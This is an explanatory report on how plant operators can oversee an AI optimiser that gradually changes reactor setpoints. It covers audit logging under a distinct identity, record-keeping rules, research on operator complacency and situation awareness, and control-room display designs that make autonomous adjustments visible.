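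Dai, He and colleagues point out in *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification* that many datasets used in intrusion-detection research do not record setpoint values. A detection program trained on such data cannot learn that the reactor's temperature normally follows its setpoint. If the temperature rose to 103 °C, the program could not distinguish an optimiser's instruction from a fault or an attack.

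Dai and colleagues write that setpoints in most systems stay constant unless the plant changes its targets or mode of operation. That is no longer true of a plant whose optimiser writes new setpoints every 15 minutes. To detect falsified sensor readings, their method makes small random changes to the setpoints and checks whether the measurements respond. These changes must stay hidden from attackers, so a plant using the method would have another program whose adjustments it needed to record but keep confidential.

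### Whose name goes with a write

Turning on logging for OPC writes does not necessarily identify the optimiser. When Dicaire turned it on and tested it, the journal recorded each write under the "interactive user", with the name of the workstation. If Joe were logged in at that workstation, the journal might list the optimiser's 60 changes as his. A wrong name is worse than a missing entry because it misleads the engineer and could get Joe blamed for changes he didn't make.

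Programs also often run under service accounts, which are accounts for software instead of people. If an optimiser, a production scheduler and a spreadsheet tool all connect through one account, operators cannot tell from the account name in the log which of them changed a setpoint. Emerson strongly discourages people from sharing logins because this makes it hard to identify who performed an operation. Yet its own service account, DeltaVAdmin, must exist on every DeltaV workstation with the same password, and various services and components run under it. Emerson does not say that OPC writes appear under this name. Even so, a plant should avoid running an optimiser under any account that other software uses.

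Logging an optimiser under a separate identity takes some engineering. In Adam's thread, Dicaire recommended a dedicated OPC server with logging permanently on, because the logging setting applies to every program that writes through a server. Adam's plant had many such connections, including links to packaged equipment and a historian, and logging them all would have flooded the journal. Another member, Youssef El-Bahtimy, suggested that the external program could trigger a custom journal message whenever it wrote a value. These messages have a character limit, and one control module can send at most five per cycle, but that would be more than enough for the reactor's optimiser to record its name with the old and new setpoints.

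### What record-keeping rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the best-known rule on electronic records in manufacturing, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 1997. It applies to the electronic records that the agency requires, for example from makers of medicines. Section 11.10(e), as quoted in AVEVA's *Audit Trail* (2025), calls for time-stamped audit trails of "operator entries and actions that create, modify, or delete electronic records". *Understanding Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems* (Zwetkow, 2015) cites the FDA's explanation that the trail needs to cover operator actions important enough to belong in the record itself, meaning those that workers would once have written down on paper.

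Read literally, the rule does not cover a setpoint change that no operator made. The FDA's later guidance on data integrity is less tied to human actions. In Emerson's summary, it defines an audit trail as a record that lets someone reconstruct the events in which an electronic record was created, modified or deleted. If an optimiser changed the temperature of a batch of medicine, an inspector could argue that nobody can reconstruct the batch's history without a record of the optimiser's writes. Part 11 would not require a refinery to keep such a record.

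Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement is not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

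Many optimisers may fall outside Article 12 even then. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An optimiser that raises a chemical reactor's yield is not obviously a safety component, particularly if the plant has a separate protection system. A supplier could argue that its product is not high-risk, even though it can shorten the time operators have to respond to a failure.

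The most specific advice comes from joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, published with partner agencies in December 2025. It tells operators of critical infrastructure to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and to configure logging so that they can trace AI decisions under an identity "distinct from any typical machine or user identifiers". For the reactor, the optimiser's entries would appear under a name that it doesn't share with Joe or the production scheduler.

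The guidance is voluntary and acknowledges that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce. Its most detailed example is a log of timestamps, inputs and outputs for a maintenance system that can only read plant data and make recommendations. A closed-loop optimiser needs at least that much logging, and its log should also include the value the controller accepted, since a limit in the control system may reject or alter what the optimiser sent.

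None of these three texts would clearly require the example plant to keep a record of the 60 writes unless the reactor made a medicine or the optimiser counted as a safety component.

### Would anyone be able to read a full log?

Engineers had a good reason to stop logging program writes. Thompson recalled software crashes, and another contributor to *Updating Alarm Priorities using OPCwatchit or Excel addin (cannot upload change)* had seen the related files grow until they filled a computer's hard drive. Even if the software kept running, an operator looking for one important action would have to find it among thousands of routine updates.

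The size of the problem depends on how often programs write. Emerson's *DeltaV Event Chronicle* (2017) gives the journal's default size as 100 megabytes, or about 350,000 records. As the journal approaches that size, the system deletes the oldest records, by default without copying them anywhere first. The table shows how long the journal would take to reach 350,000 records if it contained only these writes.

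| Source of writes | Writes | Time to fill the default journal |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor's optimiser | 96 a day | About 10 years |
| Ten similar loops | 960 a day | About a year |
| One valve adjusted every second | 86,400 a day | About 4 days |
| An OPC UA server at its rated limit | 2,000 a second | About 3 minutes |

The last row uses Emerson's limit for one type of workstation, which a plant would rarely reach for long. Logging every OPC write at that rate could be dangerous as well as inconvenient, because within minutes the routine entries could push out the alarms and operator actions that investigators would need after an accident. An optimiser that writes a few setpoints every quarter of an hour does not create this problem. The objection therefore applies to logging all OPC traffic, but not to logging changes to important setpoints.

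A plant can therefore journal every optimiser write to a setpoint, alarm limit or controller mode, and leave valve positions that change every second to the historian. If the forum's account still holds, this requires a separate OPC server for the optimiser on DeltaV, because the setting cannot distinguish a setpoint from any other value. The plant can also enlarge the journal. According to the same Emerson paper, a 4,000-megabyte data set holds about 14 million records, and an engineer can configure the system to export old records before it deletes them.

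How readable a log is depends mostly on filtering. DeltaV's journal viewer can filter entries by time, user and control module, and ABB's audit list lets users filter out specific kinds of event. An operator could hide the optimiser's entries during a normal shift, and an engineer could select them the next morning as easily as another user's. This only works if the optimiser has its own name in the log. Otherwise, hiding its entries might also hide the actions of the person whose account it shares.

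Filtering would still leave 60 nearly identical lines for one night, each differing from the one above by 0.05 °C in the third column. An engineer who already suspected the optimiser could add up the changes in a minute, but a night-shift operator who saw a steady temperature and no alarm would have had no reason to open the journal.

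## Why operators miss changes that are on the screen

The night-shift operator could have learned about the illustrative reactor's drift without opening the journal, because the temperature controller's display showed the true setpoint all night. By 9:00 am it read 103 °C. But the operator still had to notice the number and work out what it meant.

The screen may not show a change, the operator may not notice it, or the operator may notice it but not understand what it means for the plant. These problems need different remedies. Adding the setpoint to a screen helps only if it was missing, and displaying it in larger type does not help an operator who has already read it and assumes that 103 °C is normal.

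Missing information is the simplest of these problems. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, cite the accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England, where overlapping displays obscured some critical alarms. A window could cover an optimiser's changes in the same way, or an engineer might never have added them to a screen. Operators can also miss a change without either fault, as with the reactor, whose setpoint was visible throughout the drift.

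Researchers call an operator's grasp of what is going on "situation awareness". Endsley's 1988 definition, quoted in *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts about one's surroundings, which for the reactor means reading 103 °C. Comprehension is understanding what those facts mean, which here requires knowing that the setpoint was 100 °C the evening before and that the optimiser raised it to gain yield. Projection is anticipating how the situation will soon develop, which here means realising that a cooling failure would now leave 14 minutes before the trip instead of 20. An operator can read the temperature without reaching the second or third level.

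### What a screen does to a slow change

At 9:00 am, the reactor's temperature is close to its setpoint, so the loop looks well controlled on the screen. A typical loop display doesn't show that the setpoint used to be 100 °C, so the operator has to remember it.

Rounding makes the change harder to notice. If the display shows whole degrees, the displayed setpoint changes only three times in 15 hours: to 101 at 8:30 pm, to 102 at 1:30 am and to 103 at 6:30 am. To notice, an operator would have to be looking at one of those moments, or compare the number with one remembered from hours earlier.

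A change of shift can split the drift between two operators. Suppose that when the night shift ends at 6:00 am, the optimiser has made 48 writes and raised the setpoint to 102.4 °C. The day operator starts from that figure and sees it rise by only 0.6 °C by 9:00 am. Unless the night operator mentions the earlier rise at handover, nobody on duty at that point knows the full size of the change.

A trend chart plots values over time, but its scale can hide the change. On a fixed scale from 0 to 200 °C, a rise of 3 °C takes up 1.5 per cent of the chart's height. Many charts therefore rescale to fit the data, but this can hide the change too. A one-hour chart centres on 100 °C at 6:00 pm and on 103 °C at 9:00 am the next day, so the two views look almost the same apart from the numbers on the axis. Within an hour, the setpoint rises by 0.2 °C, while the temperature's ordinary fluctuations might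 cover 4 °C. A 24-hour chart with a suitable scale would show the drift clearly, but the operator has to choose to open it.

An optimiser may also spread its changes over several pages. The simulated formaldehyde plant that Amazu and colleagues used in their experiments has six sections, and operators use buttons to switch between them. If an optimiser raised a reactor temperature on one page, reduced a feed rate on another and opened a coolant valve on a third, each page would show only one modest change.

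Many newer displays use a grey background and reserve bright colours for alarms. This is a good way to make abnormal values stand out and suits the alarm rules described earlier, but it leaves a permitted setpoint change in the same grey as everything else. The reactor temperature is the same grey at 103 °C as at 100 °C, and the first colour appears at 106 °C.

### Experiments on monitoring and noticing

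How well people check automation depends partly on what else they have to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. In some conditions the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, and in others the share alternated between low and high every 10 minutes.

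After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to complacency. Predictability seems to have played a part, since the constant routines included poor ones, although the usual lesson is only that people stop checking automation that works well. The reactor's optimiser is very predictable, since it makes the same small move every 15 minutes.

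When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's performance varied. Someone who only had to watch the optimiser might therefore do well, at least for half an hour, but a control-room operator also has alarms to answer and other loops to run.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The 30-minute sessions in the complacency experiment hardly test that claim, and a night shift is many times longer. A traditional remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The reactor's operator might enter 100.2 at 7:00 pm, 100.4 at 8:00 pm and so on until morning without seeing a trend.

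In a study by Sarter and colleagues, twenty experienced airline pilots each flew a one-hour scenario with difficult automation-related events in a full-mission Boeing 747-400 simulator while researchers recorded their eye movements. The pilots watched basic flight values, such as speed and altitude, much more than the indications of what the automation was doing. They frequently failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself, and often did not check that a mode they had selected was active. Sometimes they looked at a mode indication but did not work out how the aircraft would behave as a result. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this study as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness or understanding of it. An operator may also know something without having looked directly at it.

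*Advancing maritime technology* describes the experiment closest to plant monitoring. In it, 16 marine engineers, who averaged about four years at sea, watched a simulated ship's engine room. Each completed four trials of nine and a half minutes, and each trial contained two faults lasting two minutes. The researchers periodically blanked the screen and asked them for current values and whether particular systems were working adequately. In one fault, a worn pump reduced the cooling-water pressure from 2.1 to 1.5 bar.

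Every participant looked at the fault indicators at least once while a fault was developing, yet many failed to report the change. Some gave the old value when asked for the current one. In the harder trials, some gave the new value correctly but judged the system to be working properly. The researchers counted these cases as "change blindness", a failure to notice a change in something one is looking at. They may be right, but a person who reports 1.5 bar and sees no problem may instead have noticed the change and not understood it. In a control room, highlighting the number would help an operator who hadn't noticed the change, but not one who hadn't understood it.

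The researchers also compared a display that showed every value with one that showed the most important values and put the rest behind a click. The engineers detected the worn pump and a blocked air filter faster and more often when every value was visible. The difference was not statistically significant for the other two faults. The researchers suggest that clicking took up attention and narrowed it to the area around the mouse. This is some evidence against spreading an optimiser's changes over many pages, though it comes from 16 people using small screens in online sessions.

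### From the cockpit to the control room

Aviation results apply best where the task is similar. Pilots and plant operators both supervise automation that is usually right and whose settings they can see if they look. Both also have a more immediate concern, such as altitude or reactor temperature, that normally stays under control. An operator who watches the temperature and ignores the controller's mode and setpoint behaves much like the pilots in the simulator.

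Some differences between the two cases make the reactor's setpoint change harder to notice than an aircraft's mode change, and others make it easier. An aircraft's automation changes mode at a definite moment and displays a new label. The reactor's controller stays in remote mode all night while its setpoint slowly rises, so the operator has no new label to notice. But the operator has 15 hours to detect the change, while a pilot may have seconds. The operator can also call up a long trend and may have colleagues who look at the same screens.

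The experiments also packed several important events into an hour or less. A plant may run for months between such events, which probably makes operators less watchful, but results from one-hour flights can't be used to estimate by how much. Aviation research therefore gives good reason to expect missed changes in a control room, but not a rate that an engineer could put into a plant's risk assessment.

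Incident reviews suggest that the problem also occurs in industrial plants, not only in cockpits. *Advancing maritime technology* cites a review of 41 nuclear power incidents in which a lack of awareness of the plant's state was a driving cause of 18. In another review, more than half of 58 incidents during planned outages involved errors of comprehension, such as a poor mental model or too much reliance on default values. Neither figure is specific to optimisers.

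### Operators who switch the controller off

Predictive controllers have been changing setpoints in refineries and chemical plants for decades, and some operators have turned them off rather than become complacent about them. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions*, summarise the reasons Forbes and colleagues collected. Operators switched to manual control when the controller made a move they would not have made or did not understand. Those used to single loops found the controller's actions especially hard to follow in large systems. Ranjan and Kaisare add that the difficulty is worse in plants that recycle much of their heat and material, because a change in one place affects many others.

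These operators noticed the change but had trouble understanding it. Their response was not necessarily wrong. A predictive controller can make a correct move that looks strange, but after a failure, or in conditions its designers did not allow for, it can also make a completely inappropriate one. An operator who cannot tell the two apart has to trust either every move or none.

Switching off the optimiser can also be unsafe. Suppose the reactor's operator distrusts it at 9:00 am and turns off both the optimiser and the better controller beneath it, but leaves the setpoint at 103 °C. The temperature then fluctuates more widely and the alarm sounds repeatedly. To undo the drift, the operator has to know that it happened and what the setpoint was before.

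Guerlain and colleagues, who designed the MPC Elucidator display for such controllers, argue that the experts who build advanced control often overlook these human factors. Ranjan and Kaisare found few systematic studies of the difficulty, so they built a simulated plant on which to run some. It has two reactors and a separator, and a predictive controller writes temperature setpoints to ordinary controllers, much as in the illustrative reactor. The operator gets a conventional control screen and a table of the predictive controller's actions, and the software records every keystroke and mouse movement. The simulation can be used to collect evidence about operators' confidence in the controller. The accounts of operators switching it off are still largely descriptive, and they show that the problem occurs but give no figure for how often.

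### What an AI adviser did to workload and awareness

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of simulated control-room experiments that measured the effects of an AI recommendation system. Ninety-two people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant in four equal groups. The first group had unprioritised alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI system as well. Everyone faced a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply and a cooling problem that caused a flood of alarms.

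The AI system described in the preprint of *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* was advisory. It displayed the cause of a predicted failure, even before an alarm, with a short version of the procedure to follow. Participants who agreed with a suggestion had to acknowledge it and then carry it out themselves.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had on-screen procedures without AI support with people who had both. It reports 47 participants, but its group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48. The people with AI support reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster and followed the prescribed actions more accurately. They also had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. The final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

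The AI group also scored lower on both measures of situation awareness, even though Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract that the system increased it. In their discussion, they warn about over-reliance. The lower scores deserve some caution because of how the researchers measured awareness.

One measure was a questionnaire called the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. Amazu and colleagues give its formula:

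SART = U − (D − S)

U is how well participants think they understand the situation, D is how much attention the situation demands, and S is how much attention they supply. Suppose the AI makes a task easier, so that D falls from 12 to 8 and S falls from 16 to 10, while U stays at 15. The score, U − (D − S), drops from 15 − (12 − 16) = 19 to 15 − (8 − 10) = 17. Measured awareness has fallen although the participant understands the situation as well as before.

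For the other measure, researchers asked questions during the test and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The questions, which Amazu and colleagues print, differed between the groups. Participants without the AI had to explain which of two alarms needed checking first, while those with it had to explain what the AI system was about. A lower score in the AI group may therefore reflect the different question. The same problem affects Abbas and colleagues' finding that people who followed the AI more closely scored higher on this measure, since they would know more about its suggestions.

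The participants' behaviour is better evidence. With the AI, they opened fewer pages of the plant display, and eye tracking showed that they focused more on the suggestion than on the procedure. This was efficient while the suggestion was right and covered everything that mattered. But during the alarm flood, the AI group's accuracy fell and they reported a higher workload. Abbas and colleagues concluded that operators are more likely to fail when a situation becomes too complex for them to follow the recommendations precisely.

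The experiments are stronger evidence that an AI adviser reduces workload than that it reduces awareness. The participants were students in short tests, as Amazu and colleagues acknowledge, and none of them had to detect a change that the AI had made itself. In closed-loop mode, operators don't have to acknowledge or carry out anything, so they have even less reason to look. Their awareness is unlikely to be better in that mode, but these experiments did not test it.

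### Can anyone supervise what they do not follow?

Bainbridge's paper contains the classic argument that an operator who monitors automatic control has been given "an impossible task". A plant installs automatic control because it can do the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a doubtful basis for accepting or rejecting the computer's decisions.

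Her second point is that people who control a process by hand build up a mental picture of the plant as they work, with predictions and plans that help them act quickly when something fails. This picture takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. At 103 °C, the reactor's operator has 14 minutes between a cooling failure and the trip, or 10 in the worse case described earlier. An operator who has been on shift all night will already have some picture of the plant, but anyone who has not followed the drift will assume the wrong temperature and overestimate the time available.

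Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and criteria the person can follow, and decide at a rate they can keep up with, even if this is less efficient. The reactor's optimiser already meets the condition on speed, because anyone can keep up with one write every 15 minutes. Slowing it down further would not help, because its steps are already so small and slow that they are hard to notice.

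Engineers can reasonably reply that nobody needs to follow every write. Operators have never checked each setpoint inside a cascade, and plants have still run safely. Checking every write would also leave an operator little time for anything else. Bainbridge herself cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

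The reply is right about individual writes, but the operator still needs to know where they are leading. For most purposes, it would be enough to know the direction of the changes, the total displacement from a known starting point, the remaining margin, and the reason for the changes. The table gives this information for the overnight drift and for the fouled cooling wall described earlier.

| What the operator needs | Overnight drift | Fouled cooling wall |
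|---|---|---|
| Direction | Setpoint rising | Coolant demand rising |
| Total displacement | 3 °C in 15 hours | 26 percentage points in 90 days |
| Remaining margin | 7 °C to the trip, or 14 minutes if cooling fails | 14 percentage points of cooling |
| Reason | To increase yield | To make up for lost heat transfer |

This partly answers Bainbridge. An operator cannot tell whether 103 °C is the most profitable temperature without repeating the optimiser's calculation, but an operator who knows how long the standby pump takes to start can judge whether 14 minutes is enough. That judgement depends on knowledge of the plant, which the operator may well have and the optimiser's yield calculation leaves out.

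The reason for a change is harder to supply than its direction, displacement or margin. Coolant demand may rise because the optimiser has raised the temperature to gain yield or because deposits are building up on the wall, and the two causes require different responses. A plant can calculate direction, displacement and margin from its own measurements and limits, whichever optimiser it uses. But the purpose of a change has to come from the optimiser's own calculation, and the cause of a fault may be something that the optimiser's model does not represent.

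## Displays that make autonomous adjustments visible

For an autonomous adjustment to be visible, an operator should be able to tell from the display alone what changed, how far it has moved from a known reference, why the optimiser moved it, and how much room is left before a limit. The illustrative reactor's setpoint was on the screen all night, but at 9:00 am the ordinary loop display showed 103 °C without any of this information.

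Operators sometimes write down the missing reference value themselves. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides, *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, list sticky notes among operators' memory aids. The morning shift would learn more about the drift from a note on the screen reading "100 °C at 6 pm" than from the loop display.

### The MPC Elucidator

Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, describe an early attempt to improve operator displays for model predictive control. They began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people have to notice, work out and decide to do a job. They found that the existing screens, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively support operators in monitoring, diagnosing and adjusting the controller.

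The MIT slides reproduce one of these older pages. It covers a single temperature in an oil refinery and has about thirty fields, including the present value (579.3), the predicted settling value (581.36) and the upper limit (600). To see how close the temperature is to its limit, an operator has to find two of the numbers and subtract. The controller in the slides keeps 20 to 30 such variables within limits by adjusting six to eight others.

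A patent application from the same period, *Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* (2001), describes a replacement in detail. This is very probably the same design as Elucidator, because its limit gauges, what-if tool and change log match the features in the MIT slides, although the application does not use that name. The design puts three views on one screen.

The first view is an overview for routine monitoring and shift changes. A program reduces each variable's recent history to one of seven shapes, such as a flat line for a steady value or a rising curve for an increase that is speeding up. Each shape appears as a tiny icon inside an outline of the equipment being measured. The icon is black while the variable is within its limits, yellow when it is near a limit and red when it is well outside. In a steady plant nearly all the icons are flat, so a few sloping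 ones stand out. The reactor's drift would appear as a rising line if the program used several hours of history, but a rise of 0.05 °C over 15 minutes would look flat.

The overview can also plot how hard the controller is working to adjust its variables. This could help operators notice a fault that the controller is masking, because the controller may work harder to compensate while the temperature stays level.

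The second view is a table of gains, which show how much one variable eventually changes when the controller moves another by one unit. Older products also had this table, but according to the patent application, process engineers used it frequently and operators generally did not. The new version adds a small gauge beside each variable and a symbol showing whether the optimiser is trying to raise it, lower it or return it to a resting value. Clicking on a variable highlights its row or column and opens the third view without hiding the other two.

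The third view shows one variable in detail. A vertical gauge has an outer bar for the limits that engineers set, an inner bar for the narrower limits that operators set, and a pointer for the present value. A second pointer can show where the controller predicts the value will settle. Beside the gauge is a plot of past and predicted values, with bands along the top and bottom that record how the limits have changed. Before changing a limit, the operator can press "What If" to see the controller's predicted response.

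When a user changes a limit, a log records the old and new values, the time and the user's identity, and prompts the user to give a reason. If an engineer had raised the reactor optimiser's upper limit from 101 °C to 103 °C last week, the log would show it. The optimiser's 60 writes changed the setpoint within that limit, so the log would not list them.

In such a design, a single threshold largely determines when the display would signal the drift. The MIT slides describe a gauge state that marks a variable as close to its operator limit, but they give the threshold as 1 per cent in one list and 0.1 per cent in another. If the percentage refers to the limit's value, which for the reactor is 103 °C, the gauge would change at 4:00 am with a 1 per cent threshold, when the setpoint reached 102 °C. With a 0.1 per cent threshold it would change at 8:30 am, only half an hour before the optimiser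 stopped.

Guerlain and colleagues claim that good interface design can make advanced automation significantly less complex to work with and easier to understand. They present the Elucidator as a design case study, and their abstract gives no figures comparing operators' performance on the old and new screens. The task analysis is good evidence that the old screens were inadequate but weaker evidence that the new one works, because a display can fix every fault its designers found and still fail on a busy night shift.

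### Later tools for predictive controllers

Industry contacts told Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues that plants had not adopted the Elucidator as widely as expected. Their paper, *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, also found many of the same problems in commercial products two decades later. *Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* (Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2023) still described industry's tools as "awkward, static, tabular views".

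Elnawawi and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, a refinery in Burnaby and a consultancy, set out to replace those tables. One controller at the refinery handles more than 100 variables. For each, an engineer may want to see the measured value, the optimiser's target and the upper and lower limits, which makes over 400 traces. Plotting them all would take many pages, so the group looked for a way to select the few that explain a particular move.

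The method relies on the fact that, at any moment, the optimiser in such a controller holds some measured variables at their limits by adjusting an equal number of free valves or setpoints. Together, these form the active constraint set. The other measured variables vary between their limits, and the other valves and setpoints are already at their own limits, so the optimiser cannot use them.

An ordinary gain table ignores these constraints, because it gives the effect of one change while every other valve and setpoint stays still. Engineers correct it with an operation called partial pivoting, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose that a 1 per cent increase in the reactor's feed rate warms it by 0.3 °C, and one more percentage point of coolant cools it by 0.5 °C. If the controller must hold the temperature constant, then:

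0.3 × feed change − 0.5 × coolant change = 0

coolant change = 0.6 × feed change

The original table gives the effects of feed and coolant on temperature, but not the effect of feed on coolant. The pivoted table shows that 10 per cent more feed uses up 6 percentage points of reserve cooling. With many variables, a computer does this by inverting part of the table. Some gains then change sign, so a valve moves in the opposite direction to what an operator would expect.

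The tool displays the gains as a heat map, a grid with colours in place of numbers, which users can filter and reorder. A typical use is to find limits that engineers or operators tightened, or "clamped", because of a faulty instrument or a temporary condition and then forgot to restore. For example, someone might clamp the reactor's coolant valve at 70 per cent, when the clean reactor needs about 74 per cent at 103 °C. A controller that could also change the feed rate would then have to cut it by nearly 7 per cent. An operator would see production fall but not the reason, because the limit is on another page.

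*Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) describes a step-by-step search for such a clamp. The user starts with the variable that is behaving oddly and finds its row in the gain table. Any valve or setpoint with a non-zero gain in that row could be responsible, so the user checks whether each is wrongly clamped. If none is, the user moves to the columns of those valves and setpoints, then to the rows of other variables they affect, until the cause is found. The method requires no knowledge of the process, though an experienced engineer would usually go straight to the most likely candidates.

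The table compares what three displays would tell an operator about the reactor's drift at 9:00 am.

| Display | What changed | Distance from a reference | Why | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop display | Present value only | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Elucidator | Trend icon and plot of past values | Distance from limits, and from 100 °C if the plot goes back far enough | Symbol showing what the optimiser is trying to raise, and table of gains | None before the optimiser's limit |
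| British Columbia tools | Plot of value, target and limits | The same | Active constraints and pivoted gains | None before the optimiser's limit |

Both specialised tools explain a move much better than the loop display does. However, as the last column shows, they measure how far the process is from the controller's own limits. At 103 °C they would correctly show that the optimiser can go no higher, but an operator also needs to know how many degrees and minutes remain before the trip.

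Elnawawi and colleagues demonstrate their tools on real industrial examples and compare them with current methods. The examples show that a person looking for the cause of a strange move can find it. A demonstration by the designers cannot show whether an operator who is not looking for anything would notice a slow drift.

Ranjan and Kaisare's simulated plant at IIT Madras would be a good place to test this. At high temperatures its reactors turn the desired product into an unwanted by-product, so a drifting setpoint can reduce the yield. Researchers can also connect eye trackers or brain-activity sensors. The predictive controller's screen is a table, so one group of operators could use that and another a graphical display. The researchers could then count how many people in each group noticed a drift and explained it correctly.

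### Reporting the change itself

The displays for predictive controllers show the plant's present state, so operators have to spot changes themselves. Smallman and St. John's CHEX (Change History Explicit), developed for people monitoring aircraft on a naval map, detects each significant change and adds it to a table that the user can sort. In a later experiment by St. John and colleagues, a table of this kind helped people catch up after an interruption, while an instant replay of what they had missed was much less useful.

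A change table suits an operator who has been dealing with something else or has just come on shift. For the reactor, the table would need to total the writes, because sixty lines of 0.05 °C would be as tedious to read here as in the event journal. A single line could read "reactor temperature setpoint, up 3 °C since 6:15 pm, by optimiser". That answers the first two questions and identifies what made the change, but it doesn't show why the change was made or how much room is left.

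Even a good table helps only operators who look at it. To draw pilots' attention, Nikolic and Sarter tested signals that appeared in their peripheral vision when the aircraft's automation changed mode without a command. In simulated flights, pilots noticed more of these changes, and sooner, than with the usual small labels, without doing worse at their other tasks. Sklar and Sarter found similar benefits from vibrations on the wrist. Such a cue shows only that something has changed, so it has to direct the operator to a display with the details. If the reactor's display gave a cue for every whole degree of accumulated change, the operator would get three overnight, at 11:00 pm, 4:00 am and 9:00 am.

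Aircraft modes change at a definite moment, which makes them easier to signal than a drift. The experiments most similar to work in a plant control room took place at Halden in Norway, in a nuclear simulator with licensed operators. Skjerve and Skraaning compared a conventional interface with one that reported the automation's activity through graphics and spoken messages, and found that operators and automation worked together better with the reports. This supports making automation announce its actions, but spoken messages that help during a short test could become a nuisance over a twelve-hour shift, especially if an optimiser acts every 15 minutes.

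Burns and colleagues, also working with nuclear operators in a simulator, tested ecological displays. These show the physical relationships governing a process graphically, so that an abnormal state changes the shape of the picture. For the reactor, one bar might show the heat produced by the reaction and another the most heat the cooling system could remove, so that the gap between them shows the reserve cooling capacity. Markers for the setpoint and measured temperature could share a scale with the alarm and trip limits. In the study, operators using ecological displays had better situation awareness than those using conventional ones, mainly in scenarios the plant's designers had not anticipated. This matters for masking because, as Norman pointed out, nobody can write a separate monitor for every fault that automation might hide.

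A new display usually changes many things at once, and it is hard to tell which of them helped. EPRI's *Operator Human Machine Interface Case Study* (2009) compares traditional operator graphics with "high-performance" ones in a coal-fired power plant simulator, so it cannot isolate the effect of showing an automatic setpoint change.

Jamieson and Skraaning give another reason for caution in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They examined an influential analysis that combined 18 experiments to predict how the degree of automation affects people. Most of the experiments used laboratory tasks, and only four had participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning found little support for the predictions in those four.

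They also report their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. How much of the procedures the automation carried out had a large effect on the operators' situation awareness but no significant effect on their performance or workload. A display that helps operators answer questions about an optimiser may therefore not help them respond to a cooling failure, so an experiment should measure both awareness and performance.

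Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with a single one that represents them all, a practical question that the literature on degrees of automation had not helped them answer. The same choice arises in a plant with ten optimisers. Even if each optimiser had a well-designed display, the operator would still have to work out that one had raised the reactor's temperature while another had reduced its reserve cooling.

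### Highlighting what the operator has missed

In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) trained an AI program to choose which items to highlight on a screen from which one person supervises four delivery drones. Each drone has eight readings, such as battery level and whether a rotor is working, so the person has 32 items to watch.

The program keeps an estimate of what the person currently believes each reading to be. A separate model predicts where the person will look next, and when the simulated person looks at a reading, the program updates the belief to the true value. At every step the program receives a penalty:

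penalty = Σ (weight × |true value − believed value|) + 500 × number of highlights

A failed rotor has a weight of 100 and its reading changes from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 100 points for each step in which the person doesn't know about the failure. The penalty for showing a highlight is 500 points a step. A highlight that works immediately is therefore worth showing only if the person would otherwise have stayed unaware for more than five steps.

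This approach suits a slow drift because the error in the operator's belief accumulates. Suppose the reactor's temperature setpoint had a weight of 100 points per degree and the operator last read it at 6:00 pm. After the first write, the operator's belief is wrong by 0.05 °C. That adds a penalty of 5 points a step, so a highlight would take 100 steps to offset its own penalty. At 103 °C the error adds 300 points a step, and a highlight would take only two. An alarm set at 106 °C would not go off in either case.

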